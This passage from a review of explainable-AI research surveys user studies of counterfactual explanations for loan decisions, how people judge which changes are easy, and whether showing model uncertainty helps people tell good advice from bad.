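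Even the direction of that correlation is unclear. On the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, people gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores. All the counterfactuals also came from a single method, which steers towards typical examples, so people may have seen few implausible ones.

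Researchers have also studied which advice people would follow. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two changes, either of which would reverse a loan refusal. In a pilot study with 20 people, participants chose the change that was smaller by a standard distance measure 64% of the time. The team then used 25 choices from each of 41 other people to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. In a second session, these people chose the change estimated to be easier for them over the one with the smaller standard distance 80% of the time.

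People also had limits on the targets they would accept. One person rejected any target credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the figures did not change which advice people preferred.

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima had already questioned the standard distance in a 2024 study of 362 people. According to Choudhury and colleagues, they found that people's willingness to accept advice did not correlate with its distance. The later study suggests that people want easy changes but disagree about which changes are easy. The applicant might find $10,000 of savings harder than a $25,000 raise, although the bank's distance treats the savings as the smaller change. A game-based study, *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, also found that counterfactuals based on users' own input improved learning.

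### Showing people the uncertainty

If the bank told the applicant that its model would approve her at $14,000, but that only half of similar borrowers had repaid, she could decide whether to save more. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether people make better decisions when they are shown a counterfactual's uncertainty.

People respond to uncertainty about ordinary predictions. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants had more trust in the more certain of two models. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their own decisions was about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

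Such shifts are useful only if people become better at telling good advice from bad. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging answers made people less confident and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. The results in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) are mixed. In some studies, showing high uncertainty about a model's inputs reduced trust too much. In another, people relied on the model about as much when its confidence was below 30% as when it was above 70%.

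Experts can be misled too. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells with uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the scores may have caused some of these mistakes. Counterfactuals do not always prevent such mistakes either. Delaney and colleagues describe a study by van der Waa and colleagues of a simulated insulin app, in which counterfactuals did not improve people's knowledge and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

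A bank that selects counterfactuals for low uncertainty may also make people feel more certain. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) compared explanations that display the uncertainty of a model's inputs with explanations that reduce the role of uncertain inputs. Participants reported less uncertainty about their decisions when the explanation suppressed input uncertainty, but displaying it did not make them report more than an ordinary explanation did. The researchers left to future work the cases where the model behaves inappropriately, which are the cases where feeling more certain would do harm.

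*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) uses counterfactuals to explain why a model is more or less confident. To test their understanding, participants pick the case in which the model will be more confident. Someone could do well on this test and still follow bad advice, because a model can be confident and wrong.

With uncertain outcomes, the Alien Zoo could test more directly whether showing people uncertainty helps them. Researchers could make some recommended meals fail half the time and others only one time in ten, and tell half of the players which were which. If those players avoided the riskier meals without also rejecting the safer ones, showing the uncertainty would have helped them.
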